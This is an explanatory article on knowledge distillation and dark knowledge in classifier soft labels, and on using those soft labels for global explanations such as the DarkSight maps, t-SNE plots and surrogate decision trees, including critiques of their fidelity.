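# Distilling a deep classifier's soft predictions into maps and trees that explain its overall behaviour

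## What is dark knowledge, and what is a global explanation?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a speech recording, to one of a fixed list of classes. A deep classifier does this with a neural network of many layers, whose parameters (numerical settings) come from training on labelled examples. The network computes a probability for every class, though most users see only the final class name. These probabilities show which classes the network tends to confuse and which it keeps apart. Researchers have used them to draw maps of a network's predictions, to fit decision trees to them and to divide data into regions that the network handles alike. These methods borrow from knowledge distillation, which trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) and began as a way to make models smaller and faster.

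### From raw scores to soft labels

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, which may be any positive or negative number. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that are all positive and add up to one:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$, $q_i$ is its probability, and $T$ is the temperature, which is normally 1. Suppose a network receives a photograph of a cat and produces logits of 6 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for car.

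| Class | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 6 | 0.950 | 0.67 |
| dog | 3 | 0.047 | 0.24 |
| car | 0 | 0.002 | 0.09 |

A hard label for this photograph is the single word "cat", whether it comes from a human annotator or from the network's top choice. A soft label is the whole column of probabilities. Under the hard label, dog and car are equally wrong, but in the soft label at temperature 1, dog is twenty times as probable as car. Raising the temperature moves probability from the top class to the others without changing the order of the classes. The two wrong classes together hold a twentieth of the probability at temperature 1 and a third at temperature 3.

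Temperature can still be applied when a teacher's probabilities are available but its logits are not. *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information* (2025) explains that raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to add up to one gives exactly the same soft label as dividing the logits by $T$.

"Dark knowledge" is what the soft label reveals beyond the top choice. *Dark knowledge*, a set of slides by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean from their time at Google, illustrates it with a picture of a dog. The teacher, an ensemble (several separately trained networks whose outputs are averaged), gave dog 0.9, cat 0.1, cow one in a million and car one in a billion. Softening raised cow to 0.05 and car to 0.005, which makes it easy to see that the ensemble's outputs place the dog closer to a cow than to a car.

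In easy tasks, most of this information is in very small probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, describe two handwritten 2s from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. For one of them, class 3 receives a probability of one in a million and class 7 one in a billion, and for the other the figures are reversed. The first 2 looks a little like a 3 and the second a little like a 7, but at temperature 1, confusing the two adds almost nothing to a student's loss. At temperature 20, by the power rule above, the runner-up class in each case has about half the probability of the winner and the other class a little over a third, so a student has to learn the difference.

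### How distillation came about

In the mid-2000s, the best models were often ensembles of hundreds or thousands of classifiers, too large to store on a hand-held device and too slow for a search engine. In *Model compression*, Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) passed unlabelled data through such an ensemble, recorded its outputs and trained one small neural network to reproduce them. According to Ba and Caruana's *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2014), the small networks often matched the ensembles in accuracy with a thousandth of the parameters.

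Ba and Caruana asked a more theoretical question, whether a network with a single hidden layer could learn what a deep one had learned. On TIMIT, a corpus of recorded speech, a shallow network of about 8,000 hidden units trained on the original labels had a phoneme error rate of 23.1%. A shallow network of the same size trained on the outputs of an ensemble of nine deep networks reached 21.6%, and one with 400,000 units reached 20.0%. The ensemble's own error rate was 18.5%. The networks trained on the ensemble's outputs minimised the squared difference between their logits and the ensemble's, which worked better than every loss on probabilities that Ba and Caruana tried. They point out that the logits 10, 20 and 30 give the same probabilities as −10, 0 and 10, so training on probabilities loses the difference between them.

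Hinton and colleagues then replaced logit regression with a more general recipe, to which they gave the name distillation. It needs a measure of how far one list of probabilities lies from another. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For teacher probabilities $p$ and student probabilities $q$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p, q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The divergence is zero when the two lists are identical and grows as the student gives low probability to classes to which the teacher gives high probability. It is not symmetric, so exchanging $p$ and $q$ generally changes its value. Many papers use the cross-entropy $H(p, q) = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k$ instead. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* that the two differ only by the entropy of the teacher's probabilities, which is constant during the student's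 training, so minimising one minimises the other.

The distillation loss adds two cross-entropies. One compares the student with the correct hard label $y$ at temperature 1, and the other compares it with the teacher's soft label, with both models at the same raised temperature:

$$L = (1-\beta)\, H\big(y, q(1)\big) + \beta\, T^2\, H\big(p(T), q(T)\big)$$

The weight $\beta$ sets the balance, and Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a much smaller weight on the hard label. After training, the student goes back to temperature 1.

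The factor $T^2$ and the link to logit matching both come out of a short calculation. Write $z_i$ for the student's logits, $v_i$ for the teacher's and $N$ for the number of classes. The gradient of the soft part of the loss (without the factor $T^2$) with respect to one student logit is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{T}(q_i - p_i)$$

where $q_i$ and $p_i$ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for class $i$ at temperature $T$. Both come from the softmax formula. When $T$ is large compared with the logits, every exponent in that formula is close to zero, and $e^x$ is then close to $1 + x$. Substituting this gives

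$$q_i \approx \frac{1 + z_i/T}{N + \sum_j z_j/T} \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_i \approx \frac{1 + v_i/T}{N + \sum_j v_j/T}$$

If the logits of each model average zero on each input, the sums in the denominators vanish and the gradient reduces to

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i} \approx \frac{1}{N T^2}(z_i - v_i)$$

Apart from the constant in front, this is the gradient of $\tfrac{1}{2}(z_i - v_i)^2$, the squared difference that Ba and Caruana minimised. Matching logits is therefore the high-temperature limit of distillation. However, this limit subtracts the average logit, which Ba and Caruana wished to keep, so their logits 10, 20 and 30 become −10, 0 and 10. The constant also shows why the soft term needs multiplying by $T^2$. Without that factor, doubling the temperature would cut the teacher's influence to about a quarter.

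At lower temperatures, training gives little weight to classes to which the teacher assigns very low probabilities. Whether this helps has to be tested, because very negative logits may hold useful information or only noise. On MNIST, Hinton and colleagues found that students with 300 or more units per layer did about equally well at every temperature above 8, while students with only 30 units per layer did best between 2.5 and 4. Very small students seem to do better when training gives little weight to the faintest similarities between classes. The same may be true when the student is a small tree or a two-dimensional map.

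On MNIST, a network with two layers of 800 units made 146 test errors when trained in the ordinary way and 74 when it also matched the soft labels of a larger network at temperature 20. The larger network made 67. In another experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. It still classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly after they raised one parameter, its bias for class 3, to offset the missing examples. It could only have learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities assigned to 3 in the soft labels of other digits.

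The same paper contains an early example of using soft predictions to describe a network rather than to train another one. Hinton and colleagues wanted to find groups of classes that were confused by their classifier for an internal Google collection of 100 million images with 15,000 labels. They clustered the classes by how their predicted probabilities rose and fell together, without using the true labels. One cluster contained bridges, cable-stayed bridges, suspension bridges, viaducts and chimneys, and another contained car models such as the Toyota Corolla E100 and the Opel Astra.

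### When soft labels lose the information

How much a soft label reveals depends on how the teacher was trained. The best-studied case is label smoothing, a common training technique that replaces the hard label with a mixture of the hard label and equal probabilities for all classes. With $K$ classes and a mixing weight $\alpha$, the target for class $k$ becomes

$$y_k^{LS} = y_k(1-\alpha) + \alpha/K$$

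With $\alpha = 0.1$, the targets for the cat photograph are 0.933 for cat and 0.033 each for dog and car. A network that meets these targets exactly gives dog and car the same probability, so its predictions no longer distinguish between them.

Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, showed that networks can lose information about how images of the same class differ as they train, especially with label smoothing. They projected the activations of the last hidden layer onto a plane and saw broad clusters for ordinary training and tight, evenly spaced ones for label smoothing. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, an ordinary network placed some poodles nearer than others to the tench, a fish, and smoothing almost erased these differences. Smoothing also made a teacher's student less accurate on MNIST, even though the teacher itself improved. An ordinary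 teacher with 0.67% test error produced a student with 0.74%, while a smoothed teacher with 0.59% produced a student with 0.91%. Müller and colleagues also estimated how much information the difference between two logits contains about which training image the network has received. The estimate rose early in training and then fell, especially for the smoothed network, towards the amount needed only to tell which of the two classes the image belongs to.

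Shen and colleagues disputed the practical conclusion. They averaged the probabilities over all images of a class and found that smoothing flattens these averages and reduces the variation among images of the same class, but preserves the relations between classes. They also found that smoothing pushes similar classes, such as toy and miniature poodles, further apart, and that students of smoothed teachers did as well as other students or better. In *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (2022), Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues traced the disagreement to temperature. A smoothed teacher works well at temperature 1, but at higher temperatures the student's internal representations of a class drift towards those of similar classes and the benefit disappears. A higher temperature also doesn't restore information that smoothing has removed from the logits.

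The averages of Shen and colleagues are the most encouraging part of this dispute for somebody who wants to summarise a network. A picture of which classes a smoothed network treats as alike may still be sound, although the network provides less information for separating one poodle from another. *Enriching Knowledge Distillation with Intra-Class Contrastive Learning* (2025) argues that soft labels may also lose their within-class information whenever training packs the members of a class closely together, and it changes the teacher's training to keep them apart. The length of training matters too. *Grounding and Enhancing Informativeness and Utility in Dataset Distillation* (2026) compared soft labels from a network at its tenth pass through the data with labels from fully trained networks. The early, more spread-out labels were better when the student had one synthetic image per class,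 and the late ones were better with ten or fifty.

A single temperature also suits some inputs better than others. In *Consistently Informative Soft-Label Temperature for Knowledge Distillation*, Luong, Vo and colleagues (2026) measured the entropy of soft labels, which is low when one class dominates and highest when all classes are equally probable. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, entropy at one fixed temperature ranged from about 2 or below to 4.5, out of a maximum of 4.6, so some soft labels were still fairly sharp while others were close to uniform. Luong and colleagues then set the temperature for each input in proportion to its largest logit, and their student models improved. A map or tree built at one temperature is uneven in the same way, and some of the variation it shows may reflect the scale of the logits more than resemblance between classes.

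### What else soft labels carry

The ratios in a soft label may not all reflect real resemblances between classes. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) gave points on a plane random labels from three classes, so that there was no pattern to discover, and trained a small teacher network to memorise them. A student then learned from the teacher's soft labels for 60% of the points. It classified about 50% of the remaining points correctly, against about 30% for a student trained on hard labels, so the soft labels had passed on part of what the teacher had memorised. In a second experiment, on addition with remainders, students at temperature 10 recovered all of the memorised answers withheld from them once they had seen enough of the rest. At temperature 0.1, their performance no longer depended on the teacher. Behrens and Zdeborová add that it is still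 unclear what exactly dark knowledge is and how to measure it.

Higher accuracy in a student also does not prove that it has learned the teacher's dark knowledge. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained over 4,000 models and included a control that replaced the teacher's soft labels with equal probabilities for all classes. This control, which amounts to label smoothing, frequently gave the largest gains in accuracy. Some students did agree with their teachers measurably more than the controls did, though often only marginally, and the gain in agreement tended to be greater on inputs that the teacher got wrong. Mason-Williams and colleagues regard this as a safety concern, and it is one for a deployed model, but a student meant to explain its teacher should reproduce the teacher's mistakes.

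Behrens and Zdeborová found that higher temperatures brought the student closer to the teacher, while Mason-Williams and colleagues found the reverse. Their settings have little in common. The loss that Mason-Williams and colleagues print also lacks the factor $T^2$, so raising the temperature would have weakened the teacher's share of the training signal, which may explain some of the difference.

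### Explaining one prediction or a whole network

Most familiar explanation methods are local, meaning that each explanation covers one input. An attribution method, for instance, colours the parts of a photograph that contributed most to the network's answer. In *Interpreting Deep Classifiers by Visual Distillation of Dark Knowledge*, Xu, Park and colleagues (2018) agree that such displays are informative but object that they do not scale, because nobody can understand the network as a whole by studying ten thousand of them. A global explanation summarises how the model treats a whole population of inputs. It gives less detail about each input, and it holds only for the population used to produce it.

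One way to get a global explanation is to train a simple student, called a surrogate, on the teacher's outputs and then read the student. This is similar enough to compression that both are called distillation. *Distilling Model Knowledge*, a 2015 thesis, already used "knowledge distillation" for any transfer from a cumbersome model to a convenient one, and Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, counts converting a network into an explicit decision tree as distillation. But the two have different aims. Compression succeeds if the student is accurate and efficient to run, even if nobody understands it. Ba and Caruana's largest shallow network had about 180 million parameters, more than the ensemble it imitated, and no one could have read it as an explanation. A surrogate has to be simple enough for a person to follow, even if that makes it less accurate. The idea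 is also older than compression, since Craven and Shavlik were extracting small decision trees from neural networks in 1996.

An ordinary decision tree sorts inputs by a chain of yes-or-no questions. Each question compares one feature of the input with a threshold (for example, "Are the flower's petals longer than 2.5 centimetres?"), and the answer decides which question comes next. The chain ends at a leaf, which holds a class or a list of class probabilities. An algorithm builds the tree by finding the question that best separates the training inputs by class, then repeating the search within each of the two resulting groups. A person can follow any path from top to bottom if the tree is small.

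A surrogate is only as good as its fidelity, which is how closely its outputs match the teacher's. Fidelity is different from accuracy. If a network and a tree are each right on 95% of inputs but err on different ones, they agree on only 90%, and the tree misdescribes the network on every input the network gets wrong. The simplest measure of fidelity is agreement, the share of inputs on which the two choose the same class, but it ignores dark knowledge. A student that gave the cat photograph 0.950 for cat, 0.002 for dog and 0.047 for car would agree with the teacher, even though it ranks car above dog and the teacher does the reverse. The KL divergence, at about 0.13, reflects this error.

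Even a low KL divergence between student and teacher supports claims only about their outputs. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) finds that it puts no significant bound on how much their internal representations can differ, and recommends a loss on logits when the goal is similar representations.

The form of the summary also limits what it can show. In their slides, Hinton and colleagues compare soft labels with an older technique, which arranges the classes in a tree and trains the network to predict each branch leading to the correct class. They report that this technique helps much less, and conclude that no tree can model visual similarity well. Their conclusion concerns trees of classes, in which each class has one place. A decision tree over inputs is less rigid because the same class can appear at several leaves, so a 2 that resembles a 3 can be far from a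 2 that resembles a 7.

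## How can thousands of predictions be drawn as one map?

A test set of 10,000 photographs in ten classes yields 100,000 probabilities, too many to take in as a table. A scatter plot can show each photograph as a dot and place photographs with similar soft labels close together. But ten probabilities that add up to one can vary in nine independent directions, and a page has only two, so every such map distorts something. DarkSight, a method Xu and colleagues published in 2018, fits the dots' positions and a small student classifier at the same time, so that the student can recover the teacher's probabilities from a dot's position. They compared it with t-SNE, a general-purpose mapping technique already used to look inside classifiers.

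### t-SNE as a view of a classifier

Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, start from the distances between data points. For each point $x_i$, they turn these distances into probabilities:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_i - x_j\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\|x_i - x_k\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The value $p_{j|i}$ is the chance that point $i$ would pick point $j$ as its neighbour, if nearby points were much likelier picks than distant ones. The width $\sigma_i$ differs from point to point, and a search sets it so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. That number is the perplexity, which users typically set between 5 and 50. Averaging the two directions gives one value per pair, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2n$ for $n$ points. On the map, a different formula gives the corresponding value for two dots $y_i$ and $y_j$:

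$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \|y_i - y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} (1 + \|y_k - y_l\|^2)^{-1}}$$

t-SNE then moves the dots to make the KL divergence between the two sets of values as small as possible. The map's formula falls off much more slowly with distance than the exponential one, and this is deliberate. A plane has far less room at moderate distances from a point than a ten-dimensional space has, so with matching formulas the dots would bunch up in the middle. The slower fall-off lets moderately distant points move well apart, which opens gaps between the clusters.

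The divergence penalises a map heavily for placing true neighbours far apart and only lightly for placing distant points close together. A good t-SNE map therefore preserves neighbourhoods, but the distance between two clusters has little influence on its score.

Karpathy's *t-SNE visualization of CNN codes* is an early and much-copied use of t-SNE on a classifier. It maps 50,000 images by the 4,096 numbers that a network computed for each. One display also colours the edges between neighbouring images by their true distance in the 4,096 dimensions, so viewers can see where the map has put unlike images side by side. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, applies t-SNE to the features that enter the final classification step, to check whether images of one class lie together. MathWorks' software guide *View Network Behavior Using tsne* applies it to the softmax probabilities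 and describes tight clusters as classes that the network usually classifies correctly.

Xu and colleagues object to this kind of reading. In their experiments, t-SNE tended to produce well-separated clusters even when many inputs lay near the boundary between two classes. A reader might conclude from such a plot that the network is confident about every input.

### How DarkSight places the dots

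DarkSight needs the teacher's soft labels for a set of inputs that were not used to train the teacher. It gives each input a position $y_i$, a pair of coordinates that can take any value. The student receives this position instead of the original input and learns to predict the teacher's probabilities from it. Unlike ordinary distillation, DarkSight adjusts the student's inputs as well as its parameters, so even a very simple student can come close to a complicated teacher's predictions.

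The student is a naive Bayes classifier. For each class $k$ it has a hill of probability density on the map, centred on a point $\mu_k$, and a weight $w_k$ for how common the class is. To classify a dot, it multiplies the height of each hill at that spot by the weight of the class and rescales the products to add up to one. The hills have the shape of Student's t-distribution (the name has nothing to do with student models), which has heavier tails than the normal bell curve. Xu and colleagues kept all of them round and equally wide. With their settings, the student's probability for class $k$ works out as

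$$q_k(y) = \frac{w_k \left(1 + \|y-\mu_k\|^2/2s\right)^{-2}}{\sum_j w_j \left(1 + \|y-\mu_j\|^2/2s\right)^{-2}}$$

where $s = \sqrt{\log K}$ for $K$ classes. A dot on the cat centre gets a high probability of cat, provided that the other centres are some way off. A dot halfway between cat and dog gets equal probabilities of both if the two classes are equally common.

Xu and colleagues chose this shape partly because, with bell curves, the centre of a class did not always lie among the dots of that class. The shape also makes the outskirts of the map suitable for inputs for which the teacher spreads its probability over many classes. When a dot is very far from all the centres, its distances to them are almost equal in proportion, so the student's probabilities approach the class weights $w_k$. With equally wide bell curves, moving the dot outward in most directions would instead make the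 student more and more certain of a single class.

The training objective is the average, over all $N$ inputs, of a symmetric version of the KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities $p_i$ and the student's probabilities $q(y_i)$:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{2}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_i, q(y_i)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(y_i), p_i\big)\Big]$$

The symmetric form was a practical choice because it gave more informative pictures than the usual divergence. A small calculation suggests why. Suppose the teacher gives one of two classes a probability of one in a million and the student gives it 0.05. The usual divergence, which weights each class by the teacher's probability, is about 0.05. The reversed one, which weights each class by the student's, is about 0.49. The reversed half therefore heavily penalizes placing a dot near a class that the teacher has practically ruled out.

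Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts the positions, the centres and the class weights a little in the direction that lowers the objective. It can adjust them all at once, or alternate between improving the positions with the student fixed and improving the student with the positions fixed. Alternating gave slightly better results but took twice as long. On MNIST and CIFAR-100, each dot started at the centre for the class the teacher rated most probable. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the dots started at random, and the temperature began high and fell gradually to 1, which helps avoid poor arrangements.

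DarkSight took six minutes to map 10,000 inputs in ten classes on an ordinary processor when it updated everything at once, and 48 seconds on a graphics processor. t-SNE took about twelve minutes on an ordinary processor. The gap should widen for larger sets, because DarkSight's computation grows in proportion to the number of inputs and t-SNE's grows faster. Xu's public code, xukai92's *DarkSight*, accepts either probabilities or logits, but it runs only on Python 2.7 and a 2018 version of PyTorch, so anyone using it now would probably have to rewrite it.

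### An exact solution for a simpler student

If the student is linear, no gradual fitting is necessary. Let $L$ be the table of the teacher's logits, with one row per input and one column per class. Let $Y$ hold the positions, one row of two coordinates per input, and let $W$ be a matrix with two rows and $K$ columns. The student's logits are $YW$, and the objective is the squared difference that Ba and Caruana used for compression:

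$$\|L - YW\|^2$$

The task is now to approximate a large table as closely as possible by a product of two thin ones. Singular value decomposition solves this exactly. It factors the table as $L^T = U\Sigma V^T$, where $\Sigma$ is diagonal and its entries measure how much of the table each direction accounts for. Keeping only the two largest entries, with the matching columns $\tilde U$ and $\tilde V$, gives the positions $Y = \tilde V$ and the student $W = (\tilde U \tilde\Sigma)^T$. The result doesn't depend on a random start. Xu and colleagues drew maps of two of their networks this way but reported no scores for them.

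In this version, distances on the map may also mean little even when the fit is good. Stretching the map to twice its width and halving the matching row of $W$ leaves all the student's logits unchanged, so two maps with different distances can fit the teacher equally well. The full version of DarkSight largely avoids the problem because its hills have a fixed width and a round shape. One can still turn, flip or slide the whole map without changing the fit, but not stretch it.

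### Four requirements and three networks

Xu and colleagues set out four properties that a map of a classifier should have. Dots should cluster by predicted class, with confidence falling outwards from each cluster's centre (cluster preservation). Clusters should be closer together when the classifier is more likely to confuse their classes (global fidelity). Inputs with unusual soft labels should be easy to spot (outlier identification). Nearby dots should have similar soft labels (local fidelity).

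They mapped three networks, each on 10,000 inputs it had not been trained on. All three designs were well known in 2018 and are small by today's standards.

| Network | Data | Classes | Teacher's accuracy | Agreement of student and teacher | Symmetric KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 10 | 98.23% | 99.9% | 0.0703 |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.01% | 99.7% | 0.0246 |
| Wide-ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 100 | 79.23% | 99.9% | 0.383 |

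For comparison, they ran t-SNE on the probabilities, the logits and the features in the layer before the logits. They tried perplexities from 2 to 80 and reported the best result for each evaluation, a procedure that gave t-SNE an advantage.

To test cluster preservation, they shaded 500 of the MNIST dots by the entropy of the soft label. On the DarkSight map, the dots for confident predictions were in the middle of the clusters and those for uncertain predictions were further out, while t-SNE spread both kinds throughout. For example, one digit far from the centre of its cluster had a probability of 0.52 for class 5 and 0.44 for class 0. Another had 0.52 for class 2, with the rest divided mainly among 0, 9, 3 and 8. Two digits midway between the clusters for 4 and 9 looked a little like both. The map also grouped together some 2s that the network had mistaken for 7s, which had a long top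 stroke and no curl at the bottom.

The results for global fidelity were less clear. With both methods, neighbouring clusters usually belonged to classes that the network confused, but not always, and some classes that it confused were not neighbours. On the DarkSight maps, a curve of dots directly joining two clusters was a more reliable sign that the network tended to confuse the two classes. Xu and colleagues found no equivalent sign in the t-SNE plots.

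Local fidelity has a numerical test. For each dot it takes the $k$ nearest dots on the map and averages how far their probabilities are from its own:

$$M_k = \frac{1}{kN}\sum_{i}\,\sum_{j \in S_i} \mathrm{JSD}(p_i, p_j)$$

Here $S_i$ is the set of the $k$ dots nearest to dot $i$, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon distance. This distance is the square root of the mean of two KL divergences, those of each list of probabilities from the average of the two lists. Lower values of $M_k$ are better. On MNIST, t-SNE applied to the probabilities scored best when $k$ was small, and DarkSight scored best when $k$ was large. Both did better than t-SNE on logits or features. This is expected from their objectives, since t-SNE works on neighbourhoods and DarkSight matches every input to clusters that all the inputs share. The paper defines $p_i$ as the student's probabilities, but a t-SNE map has no student,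 so the comparison presumably used the teacher's.

Xu and colleagues summed up the comparison in a table of ratings:

| Map | Cluster preservation | Global fidelity | Outlier identification | Local fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkSight | good | good | good | acceptable |
| t-SNE on probabilities | acceptable | bad | bad | good |
| t-SNE on logits | bad | acceptable | acceptable | bad |
| t-SNE on features | bad | bad | bad | bad |

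DarkSight's inventors made these judgements using requirements they wrote themselves, and the tests of cluster shading and local fidelity cover only MNIST. The bottom row is also a little unfair, because all four requirements concern predictions, whereas people usually map features to see how a network represents its inputs before it reaches a prediction. The table is therefore stronger evidence against using a feature plot to judge confidence than against drawing one.

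### Confidence from the density of the map

The entropy of a soft label, a common measure of a classifier's confidence, ignores which classes the probabilities belong to. Xu and colleagues give the example of two photographs that a network classifies as cats with probability 0.95. For one, the runner-up is dog with 0.03, and for the other it is airplane with 0.03. If the remaining probabilities are also the same apart from their order, the two entropies are identical. But the second prediction deserves less trust, because it is odder for a cat to look slightly like an airplane than slightly like a dog.

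The two photographs can be told apart by where they lie on the map. The classifier gives many cat images some probability of dog, so the first photograph should lie among many other dots, but it gives few a noticeable probability of airplane, so the second should lie in a sparse area. Xu and colleagues measured confidence by how crowded the map is at the dot. They computed this with kernel density estimation, which replaces each dot with a small smooth bump and adds up the bumps.

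They tested the measure by having the classifier decline to answer whenever its confidence was below a threshold. If the measure is good, raising the threshold leaves the inputs that the network gets right, so accuracy rises quickly as the share of answered inputs falls. They plotted accuracy against that share, with one curve for each measure. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, density on the DarkSight map did consistently well and generally beat density on the t-SNE maps. When the classifier still answered for most inputs, DarkSight density and density estimated directly on the probabilities did about equally well, and better than the other measures. Over the whole CIFAR-10 curve, DarkSight density beat two estimates made directly on the probabilities.

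That last result is surprising, because a map made from the probabilities cannot contain information that the probabilities lack. It probably arises because density is easier to estimate on a plane. Probabilities must be positive and add up to one, and confident predictions lie at the edge of the region this allows, where common methods may overestimate the density. Flattening the data apparently harms the estimate less than the shape of that region does.

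The discussion of the curves compares densities with one another but does not report whether any of them beats plain entropy, the measure criticised in the cat example. The example is therefore more an argument for the method than a demonstrated gain. Density also depends on how common each class is among the inputs. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have roughly equal numbers in each class, but in a dataset with a very rare class, even the clearest members of that class would have few neighbours and could look suspicious.

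### Checking the CIFAR-10 map

On the CIFAR-10 map, the six animal classes form one group and the four vehicle classes another. The only curve between the groups joins bird to plane. Six of the ten clusters lie along a chain that starts with truck and car and ends with bird and dog. Xu and colleagues drew the map several times, and the division into animals and vehicles was almost the same each time.

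The map can be checked against the network's mistakes using the confusion matrix in their appendix, which counts how often the network chose each class for photographs of every other class. The network made 599 errors on the 10,000 photographs. Only 84 of them, or 14%, mixed up an animal and a vehicle, although 24 of the 45 pairs of classes consist of one animal and one vehicle. The errors therefore support the map's division into two groups. They also support the bridge between the groups, since the network confused bird and plane 24 times (11 birds taken for planes and 13 planes taken for birds), while the next most confused animal–vehicle pair, cat and plane, was confused 11 times.

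The bridge could still mislead a reader about which confusions are most common. The network confused bird with cat (33 times) and dog (28) more often than with plane. Its most common confusion is elsewhere on the map, between cat and dog, which it confused 133 times, more than a fifth of all its errors. A curve on the map shows that a kind of confusion exists, but its prominence is a poor guide to how common that confusion is, and a plain table of counts shows this better.

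The map shows gradual transitions between classes, which the confusion matrix does not. Xu and colleagues looked at 38 photographs along the curve between plane and bird. The soft labels of these photographs gave nearly all the probability to those two classes, and it shifted smoothly from plane to bird along the curve. Some of the photographs may have been classified correctly, and the confusion matrix would count those as successes without showing that they were close calls. On the t-SNE plots, the same photographs overlapped in a small area where the transition was hardly visible.

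### What the map leaves out, and what its agreement scores mean

An input's best position on the map depends only on its soft label. If a network gives a plane on a runway and a plane against clouds the same ten probabilities, nothing in DarkSight's method favours placing them apart, even if the network recognised one by its wings and the other by the blue background. The map shows the network's outputs and cannot show which features produced them. An analyst can look at the images in one area of the map and guess what they have in common, as Xu and colleagues did with the 2s that lacked a curl, but that guess needs a separate test.

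The high agreement between student and teacher also means less than it seems to. The student chose the same class as the teacher for 99.7% to 99.9% of the inputs, but the positions of those inputs had been fitted to the same outputs that the student then reproduced. The fitting could move any dot in the wrong cluster to the right one. Placing each dot on the centre for the teacher's predicted class gives almost perfect agreement without further fitting, as long as the centres are reasonably far apart. The MNIST and CIFAR-100 runs started from this arrangement.

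The KL divergence is more informative than agreement. Agreement on CIFAR-100 was as high as on MNIST, but the divergence was more than five times as large, so the student matched the top choices and did much worse on the other probabilities. This is unsurprising, since a map position has two coordinates and a soft label for 100 classes has 99 free values. Even on the ten-class sets, the low average divergence may hide poor matches. A network with 94% or 98% accuracy gives confident predictions for most inputs, and a position near the right centre is enough to match those. The ambiguous inputs, which are the reason for drawing the map, are a small part of the average.

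A fairer test would use inputs left out of the fit. The basic method cannot place a new input, but Xu and colleagues describe a parametric variant that uses a small neural network to compute the position from the soft label. They suggest training this network to reproduce a finished map, then adjusting it and the student together on the main objective. One could fit this variant to half of the inputs and measure the divergence on the other half, but they do not report such a test. Even a good result would show only that the layout holds for new soft labels, since the teacher must still supply them.

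The same variant might help with the missing features. With it, every step from the pixels to the position is differentiable, so one could calculate which pixels, if changed, would make a photograph more typical, and show them as a heatmap. Xu and colleagues proposed this but did not try it. Like other attribution methods, it would explain one photograph at a time.

The CIFAR-100 map is also hard to read because its 100 classes form too many clusters to colour, and two classes of interest may lie far apart with others between them. The paper suggests choosing a few classes, rescaling their probabilities to add up to one, and mapping only those. Alternatively, it suggests printing ten small maps of ten classes each.

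### Can distances on such maps be trusted?

Warnings about t-SNE came before DarkSight. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (2016), Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson tested it on artificial data with known structure. Two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, came out about the same size because t-SNE adjusts distances to the local density. With three clusters of 50 points each, a perplexity of 50 showed well which pair was furthest apart. With 200 points per cluster, no perplexity they tried did. At a perplexity of 2, pure noise broke up into apparent clusters. *t-viSNE* (2020) presents a tool for inspecting these plots, including a heatmap that compares map distances with original distances. It also gives a similar example, in which three clusters of different spread look practically identical. This makes the advice in the MathWorks guide doubtful, because a cluster's tightness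 may result from t-SNE itself and be unrelated to how well the network handles the class.

*An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (2018) proved that t-SNE separates clusters that are distinct enough in the original data. But *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) found that real data often violate the conditions of such proofs and presented data sets with clear clusters that t-SNE failed to show at any perplexity tried.

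*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that t-SNE can also make the opposite error, drawing clear clusters that are barely present in the data. Adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance multiplies each exponential in the formula for $p_{j|i}$ by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$. This factor cancels between the numerator and denominator, so the map stays the same. But if $C$ is large, all the points are almost equally far from one another and the clusters in the data have nearly vanished. For any t-SNE plot with crisp clusters, another data set with hardly any separation therefore gives the identical plot.

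How much this matters for a classifier depends on whether one maps its soft labels or its features. The construction may need almost as many dimensions as there are points, but the soft labels of a ten-class network have only nine, so it cannot in general turn 10,000 of them into another valid set with the same plot. Features with thousands of dimensions are closer to the situation in the proof. For maps of soft labels, the missing transition between plane and bird is more direct evidence.

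Bergam and colleagues also proved that, whatever the data, a t-SNE plot of many points cannot separate a single point from all the others by more than about 3.3 times the width of the rest (or 3.3 units, if the rest are less than one unit across). In practice the gap is usually far smaller. The limit exists because t-SNE averages $p_{j|i}$ and $p_{i|j}$, which gives every point some neighbours that pull it in. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose this averaging so that even remote points would have a definite place on the map. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, t-SNE mixed the 50 fraudulent ones with the rest, while principal component analysis, an older method that projects data onto the directions in which they vary most, kept most of them apart.

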